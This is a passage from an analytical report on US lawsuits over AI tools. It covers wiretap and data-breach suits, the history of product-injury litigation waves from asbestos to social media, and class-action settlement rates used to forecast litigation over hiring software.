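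Most of these cases depend on whether the supplier counts as a third party, since a participant in a conversation can't eavesdrop on it. Some judges treat the supplier as an extension of the shop, like a tape recorder the shop had bought, unless it uses the conversations for its own purposes. Others treat it as a third party if it is merely capable of doing so. The capability test is much worse for AI companies, because recorded conversations are useful for training and many suppliers reserve the right to use them.

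Eliza Taylor phoned Domino's to order a pizza and, according to her complaint, ConverseNow's AI assistant intercepted and recorded the call. In August 2025 a federal judge in California let her proposed class action go ahead, choosing the capability test (Duane Morris, *Northern District of California Allows CIPA Claims Against AI Pizza Ordering Assistant*, 2025). Holland & Knight (2026) describe a similar ruling against Invoca, whose software detects key phrases and sentiment in phone calls.

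Companies have fared better under federal law. In January 2026, a judge in Illinois dismissed a patient's claim that the dental company Heartland Dental and its phone provider, RingCentral, had eavesdropped on her calls by using AI to analyse them. According to JD Supra's *When AI Answers the Phone* (2026), the judge held that the analysis was a core part of the phone service and so fell under an exception for the ordinary course of business. Her complaint relied only on the federal act, and a Californian would have had a better chance under state law. The patient filed a new version within three weeks.

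The suits have since reached AI note-takers, which join online meetings and transcribe them. In 2025, people who had attended meetings but had no Otter.ai account sued the company, alleging that its software had recorded them without their consent. In August 2026, Judge Eumi Lee dismissed the claims of unauthorised computer access but let those over real-time interception, eavesdropping and voice data proceed, according to Mealey's *Some Claims Dismissed In Class Action Case Against Otter.ai Over Privacy Concerns* (2026). Baird Holm's *Core Privacy Claims Against AI Note Taking Platform Survive Dismissal* (2026) reports that the surviving claims include one under the Illinois biometric law. Plaintiffs have also sued Otter's competitors Fireflies.ai and Granola. The complaint against Granola alleges that the company trains its models on users' conversations by default, according to Barnes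 & Thornburg's *AI Note-Taking Tools, Silent Recording, and the Consent Problem* (2026).

Courts are considering similar claims against ChatGPT and Grok, and Dinzeo (2026), in *AI changes the conversation around California's wiretap law*, looks to the Otter ruling for clues to how those cases may go. These are all early rulings, and an appeal could leave the question open for years, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Notetaking Poses Wiretapping, Discovery, and Ethical Pitfalls*. In the meantime, the article advises people who use note-takers to disclose them and get everyone's consent. If most companies do that, this wave of lawsuits will change many notices but few decisions about people's lives, so it will add little to the count of consequential changes.

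### Data breaches

Data-breach suits have grown even faster, with a weaker legal basis. Most rely on negligence and other common-law claims, although since 2020 California has let residents claim a fixed sum of $100 to $750 over some breaches. A defence lawyer told a conference that plaintiffs filed more than 3,000 class actions over breaches in 2025, according to LaCasse's *Understanding emerging digital litigation trends in the US*.

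The lawyer used to judge the risk of a suit by how many people a breach affected. Now she asks whether the breach will become public and whether the company must notify an attorney general. If so, she considers a class action extremely likely, and the complaint often arrives before the company has organised its response. Plaintiffs also sue the supplier whose system failed and all the customers who relied on it. An AI vendor with hundreds of employers as customers would be exposed to the same kind of suit.

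States require companies to tell people about a data breach, which gives lawyers a steady supply of clients, but people often aren't told that an algorithm rejected them.

### How long each stage took

The dates below are approximate, especially for take-off, which is the year when filings began to climb steeply.

| Wave | Law to first suits | First suits to take-off | Take-off to cutback |
|---|---|---|---|
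| Job discrimination, 1964 Act | 1 year (1965) | 5 years (1970) | 19 years (Supreme Court rulings of 1989) |
| Job discrimination, 1991 Act | Under 1 year | 1 year (1992) | 9 to 19 years (rulings of 2001 and 2011) |
| Illinois biometric law, 2008 | 7 years (2015) | 2 years (2017) | 7 years (amendment of 2024) |
| California wiretap law, 1967, applied to websites and AI | 53 years (about 2020) | 2 years (2022) | None in the first 3 years; a bill to exempt commercial uses stalled in 2025 |

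The delay between a law's passage and the first lawsuit is little help in forecasting AI claims under old statutes, because lawyers can sue as soon as a product gives them a reason. It is more useful for new statutes, such as California's 2025 law on companion chatbots. A seven-year delay like the one in Illinois would mean the first suits come in 2032, but lawyers now know how profitable such laws can be and will probably sue sooner.

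Once suits began, they took off within one to five years. Derek Mobley sued Workday over its hiring software in 2023. If that counts as the first important private suit of its kind, take-off would come between 2024 and 2028. Courts or legislators cut back the suits seven to nineteen years after take-off, which for hiring software would be between 2031 and 2047. Private plaintiffs would then have at least half of the ten-year forecast period, and quite possibly all of it, before any cutback.

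The cutback could also come much sooner. Illinois legislators ignored complaints about the biometric law for years, then amended it within 18 months of a ruling that could have cost one hamburger chain $17 billion. Congress and the states would probably respond faster to a similar threat to a large AI company.

A more serious problem with the table is that it contains only laws that produced a wave of lawsuits, so it can't show how often a private right of action leads to one. In 2008, the year Illinois passed its biometric law, Congress passed the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act, which lets workers sue employers that misuse their genetic data. It has produced few suits. Employers rarely collect such data, workers seldom find out when they do, and the act offers no fixed payment to someone who can't prove a loss. In Illinois, by contrast, thousands of employers openly collected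 biometric data in the same way from all their workers, and each worker could claim a fixed sum.

Keller's claim falls between the two. A single program scored every applicant, but she had to guess that software was involved, and she must prove that it kept her from getting a job. Suits like hers should therefore spread more slowly than the Illinois suits did, unless a legislature requires employers to tell applicants about the software or sets fixed damages for each violation.

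## How product injury lawsuits spread, from tobacco to social media

The waves of suits over discrimination and privacy were based on statutes, but someone injured by a chatbot or a driverless car usually has to rely on negligence and product liability. Lawyers have built large waves of suits on those common-law rules before, over asbestos, cigarettes and social media. The asbestos and cigarette suits took decades to change much. In the cigarette and social media waves, state attorneys general obtained the binding changes, so those changes count as public enforcement.

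### Asbestos and cigarettes

In 1933 Johns-Manville, the largest American maker of asbestos products, settled eleven suits by sick workers for $30,000 in all, and their lawyer promised to bring no more. Workers made little progress for another three decades. Claude Tomplait, a Texas insulation worker, sued several manufacturers in 1966 and lost. His lawyer then sued on behalf of Clarence Borel, another insulation worker, and won. In 1973 a federal appeals court upheld the verdict, ruling that manufacturers had to warn workers about foreseeable dangers.

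A few years later, lawyers in another case obtained letters from the 1930s in which executives discussed keeping mentions of the disease out of a trade magazine. Juries became more willing to punish the companies, and in 1982 Johns-Manville filed for bankruptcy with about 16,500 suits pending. The RAND Corporation estimated that by 2002 about 730,000 people had filed claims, and that the companies and their insurers had spent $70 billion on them.

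Regulation as well as lawsuits pushed American manufacturers away from asbestos. Its use peaked in 1973, when few people had sued and regulators were already limiting workers' exposure. But manufacturers kept abandoning asbestos even after a federal appeals court overturned most of the government's ban in 1991, most likely because they feared liability.

Smokers began to sue in 1954, and for four decades the cigarette companies paid them nothing. The companies refused to settle, spent heavily on every case and argued that smokers had chosen the risk. In 1988 a New Jersey jury awarded $400,000 to the widower of a smoker named Rose Cipollone, the first damages award in a smoking lawsuit. An appeals court set it aside, and the family eventually dropped the case.

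Tobacco litigation changed in May 1994. Newspapers began to publish internal documents that a paralegal had copied from the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson, and Mississippi's attorney general sued the industry for the cost of treating poor smokers. Because the state was suing over its own spending, the argument that smokers had chosen to smoke carried less weight. Private lawyers, several of them rich from asbestos cases, ran the suit in return for a share of any winnings.

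Other states filed similar suits. Four states settled separately in 1997 and 1998 for a total of about $40 billion, and in November 1998 the other 46 signed a national agreement worth $206 billion over 25 years. The state suits succeeded within four years, after private suits had failed for forty. The companies agreed to stop using billboards, cartoon characters and branded merchandise, but the cigarette itself stayed the same. The agreement also protected them from cheaper rivals, because the states passed laws that made cigarette makers that had not signed set money aside for future claims.

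### Fast food and weedkiller

Lawyers hoped to repeat the tobacco result with food. In 2002 the parents of two New York teenagers sued McDonald's, claiming that its meals and advertising had made the girls obese and ill. A judge dismissed the case in 2003, partly because the complaint did not separate the effect of McDonald's food from other influences on the girls' health. An appeals court revived the claims about deceptive advertising, but in 2010 another judge refused to certify a class because each child's health depended on her own diet and habits. The plaintiffs dropped the case in 2011. By then more than twenty states had barred obesity suits, and Congress had stopped most of the cities' suits against gun makers. McDonald's withdrew its "supersize" portions in 2004, but it said it was simplifying the menu, so under the coding rule the change would not count as an effect of the lawsuits.

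Private lawsuits changed the weedkiller Roundup without help from any state government. People with cancer began suing its maker, Monsanto, in 2015, and in 2018 a California jury awarded a school groundskeeper $289 million, which the courts later cut to $20.5 million. In 2020 Bayer, which had bought Monsanto, agreed to pay about $10 billion to settle most of the claims. In 2021 Bayer announced that from 2023 it would replace glyphosate, the active ingredient, in products sold to American households. It said its only reason was to manage the risk of litigation. The federal regulator considered glyphosate safe, and Bayer kept selling it to farmers because most of the plaintiffs had used the household version.

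### Blaming the design instead of the content

Under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, internet companies are not liable for what their users post, a protection that cigarette makers never had. Lawyers suing social media companies got around it by arguing that the product itself was defective, like a car with bad brakes.

The argument first won an important ruling in a case about a 2017 car crash in Wisconsin, which killed three young men shortly after one of them opened a Snapchat filter that displayed their speed. Parents sued Snap, claiming that the filter encouraged reckless driving. In 2021 a federal appeals court let the suit go ahead because the parents blamed a feature that Snap had built, not anything a user had posted. Snap removed the filter a month later and said that hardly anyone used it. The lawsuit is the more plausible reason, but on that evidence the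 change would be classified as "none of these".

Later in 2021 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Meta's own research had found that Instagram harmed some teenagers, and a group of attorneys general opened an investigation. Families began to sue in January 2022. School districts joined them in 2023, seeking to recover the cost of dealing with their students' mental health problems.

The courts have collected these suits into two groups. One is a federal multidistrict litigation, in which a single judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers in Oakland, handles similar cases from across the country before trial. The other combines California state cases in Los Angeles. Each group contains more than 3,000 cases (Bansal, 2026, *Social Media Addiction Cases Are Settling Before Trial. What Does It Mean?*). Unlike the members of Ruth Keller's class, every plaintiff keeps her own claim and has to prove her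 own injury, so a refusal to certify a class, which ended the case against McDonald's, can't end these.

In November 2023 Rogers ruled on the disputed features one at a time. She let the plaintiffs pursue claims over weak age checks and missing parental controls. She held that Section 230 protected the companies from claims that they failed to set default limits on use or to block the apps at night, because either measure would force them to publish less of what users post.

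### One verdict and many settlements

The first test trial ended in Los Angeles on 25 March 2026. The plaintiff, K.G.M., was a 20-year-old who had started using YouTube at 6 and Instagram at 11. Her lawyers compared the apps to a "digital casino", citing infinite scroll, autoplay, constant notifications and beauty filters, according to Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026). They showed the jury a Meta document about bringing in "tweens" to win over teenagers. The companies pointed to abuse at home and to a therapist who had never recorded social media as a factor.

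Jurors had to decide only whether her compulsive use of the apps was a "substantial factor" in her problems, not whether the apps had caused all of them. That test is much easier to meet than the one the fast-food case failed. They awarded $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, and assigned 70% to Meta and 30% to Google. In June a judge refused to overturn the verdict, and Meta is appealing.

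Meta's share was $4.2 million, or about eleven minutes of its 2025 revenue, which *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay and Chan, 2026) gives as $201 billion. The danger to Meta was in the other cases. If 3,000 plaintiffs each won as much from Meta as K.G.M. did, it would owe $12.6 billion. But some juries would award nothing and others far more, so nobody can value thousands of cases from one verdict.

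More verdicts would help, but the companies have avoided them. A second test plaintiff settled with TikTok, YouTube and Snap before a July trial and dropped her case against Meta. In the next test trial, which combined two teenagers' cases, Meta settled on 30 October and Snap on 2 November, during jury selection. Bansal reports that the terms are confidential. The law professor Eric Goldman told her that such settlements defeat the purpose of test trials, which is to see how juries will decide. Another law professor, Gregory Dickinson, thinks the companies are settling even cases they might win because they fear a massive verdict.

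The school districts' first test case also ended before trial. Breathitt County, a small district in rural Kentucky, had asked for more than $60 million to pay for a 15-year programme (Ortutay, 2026, *A school district's lawsuit against Meta for mental health costs*). It settled in May for about $27 million. Records seen by Reuters (2026) show that Meta paid $9 million, Snap paid $8 million, TikTok's owner ByteDance paid $8 million, and YouTube's owner Alphabet paid $2 million. The settlement was 8% more than the district's annual budget. It covers only Breathitt, and about 1,300 similar suits remain. A change won by a school district would count as public enforcement because districts are public bodies, even though they claim for their own losses much as private plaintiffs would.

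Private plaintiffs have so far won one public verdict for money and received an unknown number of private payments. No judgment in their favour requires a company to change its product.

### What the states obtained

Attorneys general have won much more. On 24 March 2026, the day before K.G.M.'s verdict, a jury in New Mexico ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading the public about children's safety. In August a judge there added $567 million to repair the harm and ordered changes to the apps, including time limits for young users. The state's attorney general told Fortune (2026) that the protections also include a ban on romantic and sexualised AI chatbot conversations with minors. That ban, won by a state, is the clearest restriction on AI in this wave of lawsuits.

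The larger case went to trial in Oakland on 18 August. Four states accused Meta of deceiving users and designing its apps to encourage compulsive use, and 29 states accused it of collecting children's data without parental consent. Meta settled in the second week, before its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, was due to testify. The agreement covers 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. It is a consent judgment, meaning a settlement entered as a court order, and the federal judge approved it the same day.

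Meta must pay $12.19 billion over ten years, and up to $17.1 billion if its rivals accept similar terms, according to Insurance Journal's *Meta Agrees to Pay Up to $18 Billion Over Social Media Claims* (2026). Texas made a separate deal worth up to $1 billion. The $12.19 billion comes to about 0.6% of Meta's 2025 revenue a year on average. The whole settlement costs about three months' profit, according to Jackson's *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids* (2026).

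The product terms apply to users under 18, and the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists the main ones:

- a limit of two hours a day, which only a parent can lift;
- a block between midnight and 6am, which only a parent can lift;
- no notifications overnight or during school hours, by default;
- no cosmetic-surgery filters, and hidden counts of likes;
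- the option of a feed that does not choose posts by predicting what will hold the user's attention;
- stronger age checks, and an independent auditor who reports to the states.

Most of these terms last for ten years. The alternative feed is due within four months of the settlement taking effect, most other measures within six months and the main age checks within a year, according to Reuters' *Factbox-What Meta agreed to in US teen safety settlement* (2026). Many of the changes will therefore arrive in 2027, the first year counted in the 2036 question. If the coders accept that Instagram's feed affects teenagers' health, they will count the changes to the feed under public enforcement.

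The limits leave infinite scroll in place, even though it was central to K.G.M.'s case. Teenagers have to choose the alternative feed themselves, and a policy adviser at New York University told Jackson that few users change their default settings. The audit reports will probably stay confidential.

If YouTube, TikTok and Snap accept similar restrictions, and YouTube and TikTok also make comparable payments, Meta's daily limit falls to one hour per app and its night block runs from 10pm to 7am. The rivals can qualify through a settlement, a new law or a verified voluntary commitment (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026, *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*). Within hours, Meta published a letter urging YouTube and TikTok to join. Critics call the arrangement "regulatory capture via litigation" (Calvert, 2026, *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General*). Like the tobacco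 agreement, the arrangement gives the company that settles a reason to want its competitors bound too. Alabama made its own deal with TikTok in September, for at least $100 million.

### How much credit private plaintiffs deserve

The coding rule attributes Meta's changes entirely to the states, which may understate the role of the families who were suing at the same time.

Private plaintiffs had done some of the groundwork. The parents in the Snapchat case won the ruling that later design claims relied on. K.G.M. showed that a jury would blame an app's design for a young woman's depression even when other causes were evident. Thousands more families were waiting with claims of their own. The law professor James Grimmelmann told Bansal and Hendrix that Meta was trying to "stop the bleeding" from these suits, but he did not expect the settlement to work because it leaves the claims of individuals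 and school districts untouched.

The case for the states is stronger. They would probably have won a settlement without K.G.M.'s lawsuit, though perhaps a smaller one. Their investigation followed newspaper reports and began before the first family sued. EPIC, a privacy group, says their claims relied heavily on internal Meta research obtained through discovery. The New Mexico verdict was more than sixty times the size of K.G.M.'s, and state consumer laws and the federal law on children's data set penalties for each violation. Meta calculated that a loss in Oakland could cost it as much as $1.4 trillion, though legal experts told Ortutay and Chan that such a sum was unlikely if not impossible. Calvert says the states were seeking roughly $200 billion, which is still many times what 3,000 verdicts like K.G.M.'s would cost.

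The states could also use a settlement to get measures that a private plaintiff would struggle to win at trial. The daily limit and the night block closely match the features that Rogers excluded from the families' case in 2023. Critics quoted by Jackson argue that the Constitution would stop a legislature or a court from imposing some of the terms. Meta could still agree to them in a settlement.

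The state settlement may in turn help private plaintiffs. People who sue over a defective design often have to show that a safer one was practical, and Meta will soon be using such a design. The agreement includes two terms meant to limit this effect, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use*. It states that it sets no legal standard of care outside the participating states, and it gives private parties no right to sue if Meta breaks it.

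### From the first suit to a changed product

The start dates below mark the first suits in each modern wave. For asbestos, the end date is when the largest manufacturer went bankrupt, because no single order or settlement removed the product.

| Wave | First suit | First major change | Years | Who obtained it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asbestos | 1966 | 1982, bankruptcy of Johns-Manville | 16 | Private plaintiffs, alongside regulators |
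| Cigarettes | 1954 | 1998, national limits on marketing | 44 | Attorneys general |
| Fast food | 2002 | None by the end of the main case in 2011 | None | Nobody |
| Roundup | 2015 | 2023, new formula for households | 8 | Private plaintiffs |
| Social media | 2022 | 2026, court-ordered limits for teenagers | 4 | Attorneys general |

Five well-known waves of lawsuits are too few, and too selectively chosen, to give a base rate. The shorter gaps in the recent waves have an explanation that should also apply to AI. Lawyers in the social media cases started with the design argument, money from earlier suits and a set of leaked documents. Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at Stanford, told Bansal and Hendrix that AI developers would not get the "5-7 years" that social media companies had to work out their approach to children. Families first sued over chatbots in 2024. Binding changes would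 come in 2028 at the pace of the social media wave, or in 2032 at the pace of the Roundup wave.

Large private payments may also take a while. Almost five years after the first family sued over social media, the largest publicly verifiable award to an individual is K.G.M.'s $6 million. Roundup plaintiffs reached a settlement of about $10 billion in the same time, but there were tens of thousands of them.

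The pattern suggests that if chatbots become safer for children, attorneys general will obtain many of the required changes. Eight of them are already seeking such changes in their suits against OpenAI. Hiring software is different because teenagers' mental health attracts politicians of both parties, while no coalition of 47 states has formed on behalf of rejected job applicants in their fifties. If Keller's vendor ever has to change its software, a suit like hers is more likely to be the reason than action by attorneys general.

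## How often group lawsuits succeed, and what they cost

A suit like Ruth Keller's puts real pressure on a vendor only if it continues as a group suit, and most proposed class actions don't. Depending on the sample, about 6% to 33% of them end in a class settlement, and almost none reach a jury.

### From filing to settlement

Lee, Willging and colleagues (2008) traced 231 class actions that raised state-law claims and entered federal court between February 2003 and February 2005. Their study, *Impact of the Class Action Fairness Act on the Federal Courts*, was done for the Federal Judicial Center, the research arm of the federal courts. Judges sent 70 of the cases back to state courts. Of the 161 that stayed, plaintiffs dropped 88, judges dismissed 46, and 21 ended in class settlements. The other six closed for administrative reasons.

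Most of the dropped suits involved very few motions and lasted a median of nine months. All five suits that judges certified for trial ended in class settlements.

The sample is old, and judges may dismiss more suits now because the Supreme Court raised the standard for complaints in 2007 and 2009. But the study left out 23 suits that were still open after at least three and a half years, and slow cases are more likely to end in a class settlement. If all 23 had ended that way, the settlement rate would have been 24% instead of 13%.

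Other samples come from organisations with more at stake. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which regulates consumer lending, was considering limits on arbitration clauses when it counted class actions over products such as credit cards and payday loans. Its *Arbitration Study* (2015) found that 15% ended in a class settlement and another 2% had one awaiting approval. *Do Class Actions Benefit Class Members* was written by Mayer Brown, a law firm that defends companies, and published by a business lobby that wants fewer class actions. It nevertheless has the highest settlement rate of the four samples, at a third of resolved cases.

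The newest counts come from Lex Machina, which sells litigation data to law firms. Global Legal Post's *Vast majority of US class action cases never go to trial* reports 1,788 settlements and 109 trials between 2023 and 2025. Plaintiffs filed 12,284 proposed class actions in 2025 and about a fifth fewer in 2024, so the three-year total is probably around 31,000, which would mean about one settlement for every 17 suits and one trial for every 280. The settlement rate is low partly because lawyers file many near-identical suits over the same data breach, and judges then combine them.

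| Source | Sample | Settled for the class | Tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | 161 suits that stayed in federal court, 2003–05 | 13% | None |
| Mayer Brown | Suits filed in 2009 | 33% of resolved cases | None |
| CFPB | 562 consumer-finance suits, 2010–12 | 15% | None |
| Global Legal Post | About 31,000 federal suits, 2023–25 | About 6% | 109 |

### Certification

Duane Morris, another defence firm, counts certification rulings each year. Maatman and Riley report in *Courts Certified Classes At High Rates Across Nearly All Substantive Areas* that plaintiffs won 297 of 435 rulings in 2025, or 68%. Masarek and Hopkins counted contested rulings and found that judges certified all or part of the class in 53%. A firm that sells defence work has some reason to stress the risk, but the two counts also cover different years and rulings.

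The rates for particular claims are more useful for forecasting AI lawsuits. In 2025 judges certified 10 of 20 proposed discrimination classes and 8 of 12 privacy classes. They certified only 3 of 8 under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, the main federal statute on tenant-screening reports, and 3 of 8 in product liability. With so few rulings, the discrimination rate could easily be 30% or 70% in another year.

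Keller's federal age claim follows the same procedure as wage suits, in which plaintiffs did better. Judges let lawyers notify other workers in 103 of 135 cases. An early ruling of this kind turned the Workday suit into a nationwide collective action. Judges granted companies' later requests to break up such groups in 5 of 13 rulings in 2025.

### What settlements pay

Fitzpatrick (2010), in *An Empirical Study of Class Action Settlements and Their Fee Awards*, tried to find every class settlement that federal judges approved in 2006 and 2007. He found 688, worth about $33 billion. Fitzpatrick, a law professor, has asked in another article whether class action lawyers earn too little, and plaintiffs' lawyers have filed his study in court as an exhibit.

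The mean settlement was $54.7 million and the median was $5.1 million. Eight settlements of more than $1 billion made up over half the money. The largest was $6.6 billion, over the collapse of the energy company Enron. Without those eight, the mean would have been about $25 million, still about five times the median.

Employment settlements were much smaller, with a mean of $9.2 million and a median of $1.8 million. Prices have risen by roughly 60% since then, so these amounts equal about $15 million and $3 million today. The figures exclude collective actions like Keller's age claim.

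Counting only settlements with published opinions inflates the numbers further. The law professors Theodore Eisenberg and Geoffrey Miller did this and found a median settlement of $11.7 million in federal court, more than twice Fitzpatrick's median, probably because judges are more likely to publish opinions on large settlements.

Annual totals depend even more on a few cases. Maatman and Riley (2026), in *Duane Morris Class Action Review*, put the leading settlements of the first half of 2026 at $53.8 billion, compared with $21.8 billion a year earlier. A single settlement between merchants and Visa and Mastercard accounts for $34 billion of the 2026 total, which would otherwise have fallen from the year before. The figures also include government cases.

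None of the five largest discrimination settlements in their list went to rejected job applicants. The largest, for $110 million, settled a case that Wells Fargo shareholders brought over the bank's hiring and lending. Three others concerned sexual abuse, and the fifth concerned the dating app Tinder charging older users more.

Another settlement in the list could decide the 2031 question about a $100 million payment. In May 2026 a judge gave preliminary approval to a $218 million deal with renters who say landlords used RealPage's software to fix rents. This price-fixing suit may be enough for a Yes if the deal wins final approval and the forecast's scorers count rent-setting software as AI that affects people's homes.

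Individual class members receive little. In the consumer-finance settlements that the CFPB studied, about 34 million people were due $1.1 billion in cash, an average of $32 each. In settlements that required people to submit a claim, the median claim rate was 8%.

### Clauses that keep groups out of court

Many people have agreed, usually without noticing, never to join a group suit. In AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion (2011), a couple objected to paying $30.22 in sales tax on phones advertised as free. Their contract required customers to take disputes to a private arbitrator, one at a time. California's courts refused to enforce such bans on group suits in many consumer contracts, but the Supreme Court held that the Federal Arbitration Act of 1925 overrides such state rules. In Epic Systems v. Lewis (2018), the Court let employers impose the same terms on workers.

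Few people will arbitrate over $30. According to the CFPB, consumers acting alone filed an average of 411 cases a year with the main arbitration organisation across six financial markets that serve tens of millions of people. Card issuers with arbitration clauses invoked them in 65% of class actions but in under 6% of individual suits.

*The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's Arbitration Study*, a critique by the law professors Johnston and Zywicki, objects that the bureau had no data on the terms of arbitration settlements, which are the typical outcome. The objection is fair when the question is how well consumers do in arbitration, but it doesn't explain why so few consumers start arbitration. In a survey by the bureau, fewer than 7% of cardholders with an arbitration clause understood that they could not sue in court. The bureau later issued a rule against using these clauses to block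 class actions, and Congress overturned it in 2017.

Plaintiffs' lawyers made arbitration clauses expensive for companies through mass arbitration. Companies had often promised to pay most of the arbitration fees, so lawyers signed up thousands of customers and filed a separate claim for each. Amazon faced about 75,000 such claims over recordings made by its Alexa devices, and in 2021 it dropped arbitration from its customer terms. Other companies kept their clauses and added rules for handling similar claims in batches. A federal appeals court struck down one version of these rules in 2024.

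It is unclear how many companies have followed Amazon. In the Carlton Fields survey, the share of companies with no mandatory arbitration clause in any contract rose from 35.5% to 57.1% in a year. But the published percentages fit a base of about 35 companies, not the 344 interviews the firm reports, so the 8.3% that had faced mass arbitration were probably three companies. Maatman and Riley, by contrast, attribute the falling number of wage rulings partly to how common the clauses are.

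The EEOC and state attorneys general can sue even over conduct that customers or workers have agreed to arbitrate, so widespread arbitration clauses should move some changes in the 2036 count from private suits to public enforcement. The clauses would also remove some of the early warnings that private suits provide. When private lawyers and governments both pursued a financial company for the same conduct, the private lawyers filed first in 62% to 71% of cases, according to the CFPB.

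### Common questions and concrete harm

Two other Supreme Court rulings affect groups whose members have signed nothing. In Wal-Mart v. Dukes, in 2011, about 1.5 million women alleged discrimination in pay and promotion. The Court refused to let them sue together because thousands of local managers had made the decisions, so no single answer would resolve every claim. The majority gave a biased testing procedure as an example of what could unite such a class. Keller's lawyers will say that hiring software is such a procedure, and the companies will reply that each employer set its own criteria and cut-off scores. Since 2023, defendants opposing certification have had most success arguing that individual issues outweigh the common ones or that a class action is not the best way to resolve the dispute.

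In TransUnion v. Ramirez (2021), a credit bureau had wrongly marked people as possible matches to a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. The class had 8,185 members, but TransUnion had sent misleading reports about only 1,853 of them to outside businesses. The Supreme Court held that the other 6,332 could not recover damages in federal court, because an error that stayed in a file had caused them no concrete harm. State courts can set their own rules on who can sue, as Illinois did for fingerprints and face scans, so some similar claims will move there.

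The three obstacles affect people in different ways:

| Person | Arbitration clause | Common question | Concrete harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job applicant | Applies if the application form or website contains one | Strong case if one program scored everyone | A lost job is enough |
| Tenant | Less likely before a lease, though a rental website may impose one | Strong case against a screening company that scores everyone alike | Clear if a landlord saw the report |
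| Patient | Federal rules stop employer health plans from making arbitration final | Weak if each denial depended on medical records | Clear if the patient paid or went without care |
| Chatbot user | Common in terms of use | Weak for injuries, stronger for privacy | Clear for an injury, less so for a stored conversation |

Job applicants may agree to arbitration by signing an application form. The 2001 ruling that extended compulsory arbitration to most workers concerned a clause in such a form at the retailer Circuit City. The software vendor may have no contract with the applicant, in which case it has to persuade a judge that it can rely on the employer's clause.

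Chatbot users have the least room to sue as a group. For example, OpenAI's 2024 terms required American consumers to arbitrate individually unless they opted out within 30 days. Such terms may not bind a parent who never opened an account, and minors can often cancel a contract. Suits over serious injuries don't need a class, because each claim is large enough to pay for a lawyer.

### Why decided cases mislead

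Success rates at each stage cover only the cases that reached it, which are not a random sample of disputes. *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (Priest and Klein, 1984) explains why. When both sides expect the same result, they save money by settling, or the plaintiff gives up. The cases left for a judge or jury are mostly close ones, where the two sides disagree about who will win. If both sides have the same amount at stake, plaintiffs should win about half of these cases, however strict the law is.

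If Congress made age discrimination much easier to prove, companies would settle claims that they now fight, and lawyers would file claims that they now refuse. The decided cases would again be the close ones, so the win rate could stay the same even if thousands more people were paid.

In 2021, for example, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi adopted a much stricter test for collective actions. By Maatman and Riley's count, plaintiffs in those states won five of six rulings in 2024 and all three in 2025. The test was still hard to pass, but other plaintiffs had taken their suits elsewhere, and those who remained presumably had strong evidence. In the region that includes Ohio and Michigan, where the appeals court tightened its test in 2023, the number of rulings fell from 36 in 2022 to 3 in 2025.

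A company facing thousands of similar claims often has far more to lose from a defeat than one plaintiff has to gain, so it settles the cases it might lose, as Meta and Snap appear to have done with some of their test cases. This may help explain why defendants win rulings on the substance of class actions almost four times as often as plaintiffs. Weak claims may explain it just as well, and we can't tell from the win rate how much each contributes.

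The first court decisions on AI will probably come from suits that plaintiffs' lawyers chose for their strong facts and companies chose to fight, so those decisions will be a poor guide to how the next few hundred suits will end.

### One hundred suits over automated decisions

Imagine that plaintiffs file 100 proposed class actions over automated decisions. The CFPB found that companies tried to force arbitration in 17% of class actions, and that judges agreed, at least in part, 49% of the time. That removes 8 suits. Applying Lee and colleagues' outcomes to the other 92 gives this result:

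| Outcome | Suits |
|---|---|
| Judge sends the suit to arbitration | 8 |
| Judge dismisses the complaint | 18 |
| Company wins summary judgment | 8 |
| Plaintiff drops the suit or settles alone | 50 |
| Court closes the file for administrative reasons | 4 |
| Company settles with the class | 12 |

About 31 of the 92 plaintiffs would ask for certification. The most likely number of trials is zero. There could be as few as 6 class settlements, at the Lex Machina rate, or as many as 28, at Mayer Brown's rate adjusted for the 14% of its cases still open after four years.

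The mean settlement, despite its distortions, is the right figure for estimating the total payout because it includes the rare large settlements. Twelve settlements at $15 million each, Fitzpatrick's mean for employment cases in today's dollars, total $180 million. Chubb's estimates for benefit-plan class actions are the best available guide to defence costs. If the 80 suits that end early cost $500,000 to $1 million each to defend, and the 20 that end in summary judgment or a class settlement cost $3.5 million to $9 million each, then at the midpoints the companies' lawyers receive about $185 million, slightly more than the classes do.

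The expected cost is then about $3.7 million per suit filed. It falls to $1.1 million with 6 settlements per 100 suits, the median payout and the lowest defence costs, and rises to about $8 million with 28 settlements, the mean payout and the highest defence costs. The typical suit costs far less than the average one, since 88 of the 100 companies pay the class nothing and 80 spend no more than $1 million on lawyers. A large employer could easily absorb the typical cost, so the fear of an unusually expensive suit matters more.

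These rates are also relevant to two of the questions for 2031 and 2036. Only 41 of the 605 settlements that Fitzpatrick could value exceeded $100 million. Fewer than one in 100 filed suits would therefore produce a settlement that large, and the rate for employment suits is probably much lower.

Required changes are more common. About 29% of Fitzpatrick's employment settlements included an injunction or declaration, a category that includes changes in business practices. If the same share holds for the 12 class settlements, three or four of every 100 suits would lead to such an order. At that rate, it would take about 290 suits over hiring software, filed early enough to finish by 2036, to produce ten required changes, and more if some of the orders didn't require changes to the software.

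## Counting AI lawsuits without being misled

Producing ten required changes to hiring software would take about 290 group lawsuits, so the forecast depends on how many people sue. The published growth rates for 2025 are little help on their own, because different counts show new AI lawsuits rising by 35%, 137% or 327%.

### Three growth rates for the same year

The lowest figure comes from the *AI Disputes Monitor*, a database that the consulting firm J.S. Held compiles from public sources for lawyers. The firm also supplies expert witnesses for AI disputes, so it benefits when the subject looks urgent. The database covers federal, state and foreign courts and most kinds of AI, including facial recognition, hiring software and self-driving cars. According to Ocean Tomo, a J.S. Held business, plaintiffs filed 62 of these suits in 2024 and 84 in 2025.

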